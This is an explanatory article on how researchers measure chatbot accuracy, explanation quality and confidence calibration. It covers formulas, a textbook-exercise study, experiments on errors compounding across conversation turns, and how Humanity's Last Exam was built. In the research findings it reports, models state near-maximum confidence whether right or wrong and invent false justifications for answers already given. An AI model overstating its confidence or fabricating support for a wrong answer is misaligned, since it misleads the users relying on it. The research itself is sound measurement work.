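# Overconfidence and misinformation in chatbot answers to hard or misleading questions: how accuracy and explanation quality are measured

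## What accuracy, explanation quality and confidence mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language. They answer many questions correctly but also give wrong answers, particularly when a question is difficult or contains a misleading premise, and a wrong answer tends to read as smoothly and confidently as a right one. Researchers study this problem by grading the answers and the explanations that come with them, and by comparing a model's confidence with how often it is right. The results depend heavily on exactly what researchers count, so the terms need careful definition.

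### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or piece of a word. The chatbot picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.15. If the chatbot picks "Sydney", the sentence is wrong but reads just as fluently.

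The text so far includes the user's earlier questions and the model's earlier replies, so the same question can get one answer in a new conversation and another after ten related questions. Researchers say that related questions have a shared context when they are asked in the same conversation, and separate contexts when each is asked in a new one.

Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, and then adjust it so that it gives useful replies. Prediction rewards text that resembles the training text, so a high token probability reflects what sounds plausible, not verified fact (*Certainty robustness*, 2026). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Any large collection of text contains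 thousands of birthdays, but a particular researcher's may appear once or never. A model can therefore learn how birthdays are written without learning the right date, so a fluent tone is poor evidence of correctness.

### Answer, explanation and confidence

Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number. The chatbot says no, because 91 is divisible by 3, and adds that it is 95% sure. The answer is right, since 91 is 7 times 13, but the explanation is wrong, since 3 does not divide 91. Nobody can judge the 95% from this reply alone, because assessing a stated probability takes a record of many answers.

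Accuracy is the share of all questions asked that the model answered correctly. Studies mark the answers against a key, and errors in the key make the measured accuracy wrong. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to two models and then inspected every apparent mistake by hand. Some were correct answers in a form that the automatic marking did not accept. Correcting these and dropping one disputed question raised accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 91.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Such errors also distort studies of confidence, because a correct answer given with high confidence looks like overconfidence if the key rejects it.

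An explanation is the set of reasons a model gives the reader for its answer. It need not describe the computation that produced the answer. Graders check whether the explanation's statements are true and whether they support the conclusion. A short answer key is rarely enough for this, so studies use human experts or a model judge, which is another language model. The difference between explanation quality and accuracy affects how people write tests. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) encouraged contributors to alter a question if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Contributors could, for example, change the number of options.

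*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found in experiments that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The terms "error", "hallucination" and "misinformation" overlap but have different meanings. An error is anything incorrect, including a slip in arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" only for a plausible falsehood, so every hallucination is an error, but a spelling mistake is not a hallucination. Other researchers use the word for statements that have no basis in the user's prompt or the training data, and some tests report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Misinformation is false information that reaches a reader, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, so a falsehood that a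 model produces only in a laboratory test does not count. A chatbot can spread misinformation without inventing anything, for example by repeating a false news story to a user.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers express confidence as a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that an answer is right. They obtain this number by four methods, which often give different values.

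Token probability comes directly from the computation that produces the text. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher reads the probability of each answer letter. Free text is harder because the same answer can be worded in several ways, which split its probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Multiplying token probabilities would also penalize long answers, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean instead. They also tested how much the score depends on the preceding text by keeping each answer fixed and changing only what came before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had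 originally produced the answer. Token probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models.

Stated confidence is how confident a model says it is in its answer, as a number or in words. Phan and colleagues ask for a percentage along with the answer. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) instead shows the model the question and its full response afterwards, and asks for a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) also tried a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted into evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers chose this spacing, and a different one would give different results.

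Stated confidence is popular because it works with any chatbot. But the chatbot generates the number as text, and it can be almost uninformative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (small by current standards) report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt only asks for a percentage, whether the answer is right or wrong.

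A researcher can also give an answer back to the model and ask whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues do this with a prompt that contains the question, a proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They call the probability that the model assigns to the first option P(True). *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) divides the probability of "True" by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False", so that other possible tokens do not affect the score. Meyer and colleagues worked without token probabilities and asked the model to state P(True) as a number in a second request, so the label covers two different procedures. They then reworded the request in equivalent ways while holding the answers fixed. The rewording moved the scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off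 of 0.8.

Researchers can measure confidence without asking the model to assess itself. They ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer returns. Matta and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question and used a model judge to group those with the same meaning. If 12 of the 16 name the same city, the confidence in that city is 0.75. The method assumes that a model's answers vary when it lacks the fact and stay constant when it has it. This assumption fails when a model consistently repeats the same mistake. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers per question, and all three repeated the original mistake in four of the nine errors by DeepSeek Flash and two of the eight by Claude Sonnet 5. In its review of earlier work, *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to look for agreement across different models, because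 they often make different mistakes.

### The measures and their formulas

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, in other words, about 80 should be right. The simplest check compares averages over a whole set of questions:

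overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

A negative result means underconfidence. Because the result is an average, opposite errors can cancel out. A model that is 20 points overconfident on half of the questions and 20 points underconfident on the other half has an overall overconfidence of zero.

Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancellation between groups. The researcher sorts the N answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. For each group g, let n_g be the number of answers, a_g their accuracy and c_g their mean confidence. Then

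ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |a_g − c_g|

The bars mark the absolute value, so a gap counts the same in either direction. For that reason ECE does not reveal whether a model is too sure or not sure enough, and Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report overconfidence beside it. A close relative is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which Phan and colleagues use:

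RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_g / N) × (a_g − c_g)² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. With the same groups, the RMS figure is never smaller than the ECE.

Both numbers depend on how a study divides its bins and what it puts in them. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Michael and colleagues use ten bins of equal width plus an eleventh for answers given with complete certainty. Most studies include only the model's confidence in the answer it chose, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues include its confidence in all four options of each question. A model with an ECE of 0.10 in one paper may therefore not be better calibrated than a model with an ECE of 0.15 in another.

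The Brier score needs no groups. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the original version for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. In its usual form today, c is the confidence in an answer, y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (c − y)²

Lower scores are better. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. Someone who always states 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

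Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In plain terms, pick one right and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving every score would change the calibration but leave AUROC the same.

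### A worked example

For example, a model might answer 20 questions, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 60%. If six of the first ten answers and five of the second ten are right, its accuracy is 55% (11 of 20). Its mean confidence is 75%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The first group has a gap of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and the second a gap of 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Each group holds half of the answers:

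ECE = ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.20

RMS calibration error = √(½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.01) = √0.05 ≈ 0.22

For the Brier score, a right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.36 = 5.90, and dividing by the 20 answers gives 0.295. AUROC compares each of the 11 right answers with each of the 9 wrong ones, for 99 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 30 pairs, and 49 are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore 54.5 / 99, or about 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

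Two other models get the same 11 answers right. One assigns 55% confidence to every answer, while the other assigns 90% to each right answer and 80% to each wrong one.

| Measure | 90% or 60%, as above | Always 55% | 90% if right, 80% if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Mean confidence | 75% | 55% | 85.5% |
| Overconfidence | 20 points | 0 | 30.5 points |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0.415 |
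| RMS calibration error | 0.22 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Brier score | 0.295 | 0.2475 | 0.2935 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The model that always reports 55% confidence has an ECE of zero, but a reader learns only that nearly half its answers are wrong and can't tell which. Matta and colleagues use this kind of constant prediction to argue that calibration alone is an inadequate standard. The model in the last column has by far the worst calibration, yet a reader who noticed the pattern could discard every answer given at 80% confidence and keep only correct ones.

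The Brier score combines the two qualities, so it does not settle the matter either. When all the answers in a group have the same confidence, the score equals the square of the RMS calibration error plus the weighted average of a_g × (1 − a_g), which *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, calls refinement. Refinement is small when groups are almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. The Brier score is 0.05 + 0.245 = 0.295 for the original model and 0 + 0.2475 = 0.2475 for the constant one. The original model separates right from wrong answers very slightly better, but its poor calibration gives it a worse score overall.

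A study should name both its measure and its method of reading confidence, because published comparisons of these methods disagree. Matta and colleagues put 1,500 factual questions to one of the Qwen models and found that agreement among 16 answers ranked right answers above wrong ones far better (AUROC 0.825) than stated confidence (0.559) or P(True) (0.596). Meyer and colleagues tested two models and found that stated confidence did better (0.956 and 0.937) than agreement with three extra answers (0.765 and 0.790). Neither result establishes a best method in general, because the studies used different models, questions and numbers of repeated answers, and the second rests on fewer than ten errors per model.

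The choice of questions matters as much. Suppose the 20 questions that the constant model answered with 55% confidence were ten in chemistry, with eight right, and ten in history, with three right. Its ECE is zero over the whole test but 0.25 within each subject, because it is underconfident in chemistry and overconfident in history. Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, a combination called the hard-easy effect, can cancel out in the same way.

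## Textbook questions graded by experts, asked together and asked apart

Textbook exercises are useful for studying chatbot answers because they come with published solutions and often require a reason as well as a conclusion. In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers at George Mason University gave it exercises from a software testing textbook. They graded its answers and explanations separately, and asked related questions both in one conversation and in separate ones. The sample was small and that version of ChatGPT has since been replaced, but later experiments have made the same comparison with many more questions and newer models.

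### The software testing study

*ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) took its questions from the first five chapters of *Introduction to Software Testing* by Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt. The researchers used every exercise with a published student solution, 40 questions in all, and judged that ChatGPT could answer 31 of them in text. The abstract describes ChatGPT as "able to respond to 77.5% of the questions", which is the share the researchers selected, not a measure of answer quality.

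One exercise concerns coverage criteria, which are rules for what a set of tests must exercise, such as every line or every branch of a program. Criterion C1 subsumes criterion C2 if every test set that satisfies C1 also satisfies C2. Students are told to assume that C1 subsumes C2, that test set T1 satisfies C1, and that test set T2 satisfies C2. The answer to "Does T1 necessarily satisfy C2?" is yes, by definition, and the answer to "Does T2 necessarily satisfy C1?" is no. Students must also explain why T1 can miss a fault that T2 reveals. T1 meets the requirements of C2 but need not contain the same tests as T2, so T2 may include the one input that triggers the fault. Anyone who guesses yes or no has an even chance of being right, so the explanation is better evidence of understanding. On the chapter about coverage, the researchers concluded that ChatGPT did not seem to know how to decide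 whether a test set satisfies a criterion.

Because ChatGPT's replies vary, the researchers asked each question three times. People who had taken or taught a software testing course then marked every answer and every explanation as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

The researchers compared shared and separate contexts using 27 sub-questions, which gave 81 responses in each condition. In the shared context, 49.4% of answers were fully correct, compared with 34.6% in separate contexts. If partially correct responses are also counted, 55.6% of answers and 53.0% of explanations in the shared context were acceptable.

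Answers and their explanations usually received the same mark. The two marks differed in 11.8% of the 93 responses to the 31 questions. However, six of the 52 correct answers, or about one in nine, came with an incorrect explanation.

An exercise about a short Java method shows how this can happen. The book distinguishes a fault (a defect in the code), an error (an incorrect internal state while the program runs) and a failure (incorrect behavior visible from outside). The method should count the numbers in a list that are odd or positive, but it misses negative odd numbers because it checks for a remainder of 1 after division by two, and Java gives −1 for them. One part of the exercise asks for a test that causes an error without a failure, if one exists. ChatGPT replied correctly that none does, but its explanation was about a different defect. It said that a null pointer exception, a crash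 caused by missing data, would stop the program. The textbook's reason is that the program never repairs an incorrect state, so every error ends in a failure.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT how confident it was, and it used four different phrases. Its answers were worse when it said it was "highly confident" than when it said "confident". About half were wrong in the first case, while correct answers outnumbered incorrect ones by two to one in the second. It used the other two phrases too rarely to support a conclusion. The researchers collected three answers to each question but asked for confidence only once, so they could not match a confidence report to each answer. They also could not calculate a calibration error from words alone.

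### What a sample of six exercises can show

ChatGPT gave 40 correct responses with shared context and 28 without it, a difference of 12 responses, or 14.8 percentage points. If all the responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference would run from about zero to 30 points. But the 27 sub-questions come from only six exercises, and each sub-question appears three times, so ChatGPT could get several answers wrong by misunderstanding one piece of code.

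Survey statisticians estimate the cost of such grouping with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of responses per group and ρ is the correlation between responses in the same group. With 81 responses from six exercises, m is 13.5. A correlation of 0.2, chosen for illustration, gives a design effect of 3.5, so the 81 responses would carry about as much information as 23 independent ones. Using the same sub-questions in both conditions recovers some precision, but six exercises are still too few to establish that shared context helps in general. The researchers call the improvement marginal.

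The totals also changed between versions of the paper, because the researchers narrowed the set of questions they counted. An earlier version tabulates 120 responses, three to each of the 40 questions. Of these, 65 (54%) had fully correct answers and 72 (60%) had correct or partially correct ones. The conclusion of that version gives the share of correctly answered questions as 37.5%, which does not match its own table. The later count of 93 responses covers only the 31 questions that the researchers considered answerable in text. The headline figure of 55.6% corresponds to 45 of the 81 shared-context responses. A single accuracy figure from this study is therefore hard to interpret unless it is quoted with the questions and condition it covers.

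The researchers did not give ChatGPT the textbook chapters, and they attributed some of its mistakes to missing definitions of fault, error and failure. Programmers often use those words loosely, so a mark of "incorrect" could reflect unfamiliarity with the book's vocabulary. But the student solutions were available online, and ChatGPT's training data may have included some of them, which could have raised its score.

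### Why an earlier answer can help or hurt

An early part of an exercise often supplies something that a later part needs. ChatGPT is better placed to repair the Java method if it has already identified the fault correctly, but if it has settled on the wrong fault, it may repair something that was never broken. When the researchers asked for a repair, ChatGPT did something close to this. It proposed a check for missing data, which didn't change how the method treated negative odd numbers.

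The researchers examined the 14 incorrect answers from one round of shared-context questions and attributed them to missing knowledge, a wrong assumption about what mattered, or both. They noted that one such mistake could cause errors in every later part of the exercise. They then rewrote the prompt for the failed repair to rule out the check for missing data, state that zero is not positive and explain the expected result. ChatGPT then found a correct repair. This was a single case with generous hints, so it shows only that better information in the prompt could turn a wrong answer into a correct one.

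A short calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let p be the probability that the model answers the first part correctly. Let h be its accuracy on the second part after a correct first answer, and w its accuracy after a wrong one. Then

accuracy on the second part in a shared context = p × h + (1 − p) × w

Suppose h is 0.9, w is 0.2, and the model scores 0.7 when it gets the second part in a separate conversation. With shared context, it scores 0.76 if p is 0.8 and 0.55 if p is 0.5. The two arrangements score the same when p is about 0.71. With these invented numbers, shared context helps on exercises that begin with an easy question and hurts on those that begin with a trap.

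The formula doesn't show why w is low. The model may reason correctly from a false premise, like a student who copies a wrong figure from part (a) into part (b). Or earlier mistakes may make new, unrelated mistakes more likely. The George Mason study can't separate these explanations, because ChatGPT produced its own errors and the later parts depended on the earlier ones. To tell them apart, researchers have to plant the errors themselves or mark each step separately.

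### Experiments with errors in the conversation

A chatbot can build on its own mistake even within a single reply. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. More than 95% of the replies began with "yes" or "no", before any reasoning. Average accuracy was 39.87% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4.

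After giving a wrong answer in their first word, the models justified it with false claims. GPT-4 denied that 10,733 is prime and gave the factors 3 and 3,577, whose product is 10,731. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly answered no. In such checks, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. The models therefore produced most of these claims to fit an answer they had already given, not because they lacked the relevant knowledge.

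Within each set, every question had the same correct answer, so the low accuracy partly reflects which word a model tended to start with. In the follow-up checks, "no" was the right reply to a false claim, so a general tendency to say "no" would have raised the recognition rate. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", the models answered all the senator questions correctly and got at most 10% of the prime-number questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. But in about 95% of its remaining wrong answers, GPT-4 made claims that it could recognize as false in a new conversation.

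Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of past mistakes from the effect of a false premise. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to five-letter words. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

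Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the conversation rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, running without a separate reasoning step, were almost perfect after 100 error-free turns but got worse when the history contained errors, so the length of the conversation did not cause the decline. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes. When the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, their accuracy stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without such reasoning, removing the earlier turns reduced the effect of the errors.

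A similar effect appears with ordinary test questions, which are closer to textbook questions than adding numbers is. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put a wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had given it earlier, then asked the same question again. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered it by 39%. Smaller open models lost between 10% and 42% of their performance after one planted mistake and between 24% and 62% after five.

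The models' errors were mostly copies of the planted wrong answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, a model that errs at random would choose the planted option in about a third of its errors. After ten repetitions of the planted answer, that answer accounted for 75% to 99% of the errors made by the seven open models. A model's initial accuracy on a question only weakly predicted whether it would resist the planted answer. The models' answers also became more uniform across repeated attempts, so confidence measured by agreement would rise while a model was copying an error.

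Few users ask the same question ten times and get the same wrong answer each time without objecting, so these figures describe severe conditions. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, used more realistic mistakes. They collected incorrect solutions written by capable open models, placed one or two before the problem, and told the model being tested to check each draft before solving the problem from scratch. They kept only problems of medium difficulty, which the models that wrote the drafts had sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct solutions for some of the 11 models on 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

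| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

The strongest commercial models lost little or no accuracy, and on another set of competition problems GPT-5 scored slightly higher with one wrong draft than without. The smaller GPT-OSS model lost more than half its accuracy. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem. In an arithmetic puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, new attempts still resembled the faulty draft more than attempts made without a draft did.

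This appears to contradict the finding of Sinha and colleagues that reasoning removes the effect, since all the models in the table reason before they answer, but the tasks differ. In the running-total experiment, a model could do the next addition without re-examining its past work, and the Qwen3 models did so. Cheng and colleagues told models to study a wrong solution to the same problem they had to solve. Multi-part textbook exercises fall between the two, because a new question about a definition can stand alone, while a request to repair a fault sends the model back to its earlier diagnosis.

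### Information that arrives in pieces

The best-known experiment on long conversations addresses another difficulty, that users often leave out information the model needs. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues divided each of 600 complete instructions into small pieces. The instructions covered tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school mathematics problems. One original problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight. The user gives the rate at which he makes snowballs, the number he needs and the rate at which they melt in later turns.

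Another language model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers ran each combination of task, model and condition ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Average performance was 39% lower than with the complete instruction. In a control condition, the models received all the pieces at once as a list and kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss.

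Laban and colleagues also compared good and bad runs of the same task. They defined aptitude as the score at the 90th percentile of the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the models received the instruction in pieces rather than all at once, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the task in a good run, but their scores varied much more between runs. They tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then stick to it. Minimizing the randomness of the output nearly eliminated the variation for GPT-4o when it had the complete instruction, but a gap of about 30 points remained in the piecemeal conversations.

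Repeating the user's information helped. The researchers tested this on four of the tasks, with these average scores:

| How the user gave the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces at once, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
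| One piece per turn, with a full summary at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Even after the full summary, both models scored well below their results with the list alone. They had all the information by then, and the difference between the two conditions was the earlier conversation.

The 39% figure does not apply when a user asks several complete questions in a row. Laban and colleagues distinguish their design from "episodic" conversations, in which each turn is a task that can stand alone, and argue that episodic tests make models look better. The George Mason sub-questions were mostly episodic, which may partly explain why a shared context was associated with higher accuracy in that study, while a long conversation was associated with lower accuracy in Laban and colleagues' study.

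Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. The modest fall in aptitude fits this reading, as does a training result from Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026). In *Found in Conversation*, they trained models that received information in pieces to imitate their own behavior with the complete instruction. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their performance with complete instructions. The weakness is therefore at least partly a matter of training. The distinction matters little to users of models without this training, who still get a wrong answer at the end of the conversation.

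Scores also fall in more natural conversations, but the reasons are harder to identify. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5 dropped from 75.2 points on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. But patients' later questions differ from their first ones and may be harder. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up. The researchers caution that the model judge did not see the tool results from earlier tasks, which may explain some of the drop. *TurnWise* (2026) partly avoids this difficulty by comparing each model's performance in conversation with its own performance on single questions, and GPT-5 Chat still did worse in conversation.

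### Removing the model's own replies

A cleaner way to measure carry-over is to keep the user's messages and delete only the model's replies. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested each model on 48 tasks, with and without its earlier replies. Across the models, 34 cases succeeded only when the replies were removed, and five succeeded only when they were kept. When its replies were kept, Mistral-7B tended to keep responding at the last turn that it needed more information, whereas it answered when they were removed. The effect was clearer for some models than others, and it was not statistically significant for Llama 4 Scout.

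*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested the same intervention on questions about videos, using six models and 3,218 questions per model. Deleting the earlier replies and generating the final answer again improved the accuracy of all six models by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. This recovered only part of the accuracy the models had lost by receiving the question over several turns, so their earlier replies were not the only cause of the loss. When the researchers inserted wrong replies, later answers shifted toward the errors.

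Chatbots sometimes need to see their earlier replies, because users refer back to them in ordinary conversations ("Reflect on your response"). *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) sorts users' messages into follow-ups to an earlier turn and new, self-contained requests. Seeing its own earlier replies helped the model most with follow-ups and made little difference to new requests.

Models sometimes fail because they don't apply a question they remember, rather than because an old answer misleads them. This was the main problem in *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026), which tested whether models that process sound and images as well as text could apply a question from earlier in the conversation to new material. Qwen3-Omni could recall the question 96.8% of the time but answered correctly only 81.8% of the time. Restating the question corrected between 12.7% and 35.3% of the cases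 and spoiled at most 1%. Neutralizing the outdated answer was less reliable and lowered accuracy for two of the three models. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found a related failure, in which leading models kept treating instructions as valid after the user had dropped them.

### Question order and batches

The order of questions can matter even when they do not depend on one another. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined questions that occurred more than once in a collection of 100 conversations and found that a Llama 3.1 model sometimes gave a faulty reply in one conversation and an acceptable one in another. Such changes were generally more common when the conversation stayed on one topic, as it does in a textbook exercise. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that earlier answers to opinion questions also steered later ones. The effect varied with the model,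 its release and the developer's standing instructions, so researchers can't measure it once and apply the same correction to every chatbot.

Developers save money by batching, which means sending several questions in one message. Unlike in a conversation, the model can read all the questions before answering any. Results depend on how many questions are in a batch and how they relate to one another. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) reports tests of three Qwen3 models on batches of 1 to 64 randomly grouped questions. Accuracy was stable at first and then fell sharply as batches grew, most of all for the smallest model.

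Models can answer more accurately when related questions are asked together. *SCBO* (2026) arranges questions from a social survey by meaning and asks a model to predict people's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.7-Max were more accurate with batches of every size tested than with single questions, and DeepSeek did best with about 8 to 16 questions per batch. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) found that when reasoning models received several questions from the same test together, they used fewer reasoning tokens and their accuracy stayed level or improved slightly. The prompt also told them to plan ahead and answer "cheaply and efficiently", which may explain some of the reduction in tokens.

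These results make the George Mason finding more plausible, since 27 sub-questions spread over six exercises form small groups of closely related questions. They do not confirm it, because predicting survey responses and explaining faults in a program are different tasks, and the models come from different generations.

### Designing a test with related questions

A researcher testing a chatbot on textbook exercises should first decide which use the test represents. A student who works through an exercise in one sitting asks each question in a shared context, while someone who looks up a single point asks without one. Neither condition gives the model's true accuracy, and a study that reports only one can't show whether the shared context helped or hurt the answers.

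To find out why the results differ, the researcher needs more than the two conditions that the George Mason team used. Four versions of each sub-question would separate the main explanations:

| Version | What the model sees before the sub-question |
|---|---|
| Separate | Only the code, data and definitions that the sub-question needs |
| Questions only | The earlier sub-questions without any replies |
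| Own replies | The earlier sub-questions and the model's replies to them |
| Corrected replies | The earlier sub-questions with correct answers from the key |

The difference between "own replies" and "questions only" measures the net effect of the model's earlier output, both helpful and harmful. The difference between "corrected replies" and "own replies" measures how much the model's early mistakes hurt its later answers. The separate version of each sub-question must include every fact needed to answer it. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the effect of missing information with the benefit of conversation.

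If a model names the wrong fault in part (a) and then gives the right repair for that fault in part (b), its answer to (b) should still count as wrong in the accuracy figure, because it would mislead a student who relied on it. A second mark can record whether the step was valid given the earlier answer, much as Sinha and colleagues credited a correct addition to an incorrect total. If accuracy is low but most steps are valid, the remedy is to catch the first mistake. If the steps themselves get worse, starting a new conversation may help more.

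The researcher should ask independent sub-questions in several random orders. Dependent ones have to stay in order, and for these the researcher should repeat the whole exercise from the beginning. Repeating only the last part would keep any early mistake and make the model look more consistent than it is. The researcher should also ask the model for its confidence in every repetition. It matters whether this happens in the same conversation or a new one, because models tend to be more confident in answers they treat as their own.

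Finally, the unit of statistical analysis should be the exercise rather than the individual response. The researcher can resample whole exercises with replacement thousands of times, recalculating the difference between conditions each time. The spread of the results shows how much the conclusion depends on a few exercises. With only six exercises, this method gives a rough answer, so adding exercises helps far more than repeating the same ones.

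## Hard exams with a fixed answer key

Expert graders can mark a few dozen textbook answers, but comparing many models on thousands of questions requires an exam that a computer can mark against a key of short answers. Many older exams have become too easy for this. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models already score above 90% on Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a popular general-knowledge test. Exam writers have therefore looked for questions that models fail, which keeps the exam difficult but also changes what the accuracy and calibration figures mean.

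### Building and marking Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known exam of this kind. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. Most of the contributors were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

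Every question first went to several leading models. Exact-answer questions advanced only if the models failed them, and multiple-choice questions only if the models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the subject then scored the questions and sent comments to the contributors. In a second round, the organizers and expert reviewers decided which questions to accept.

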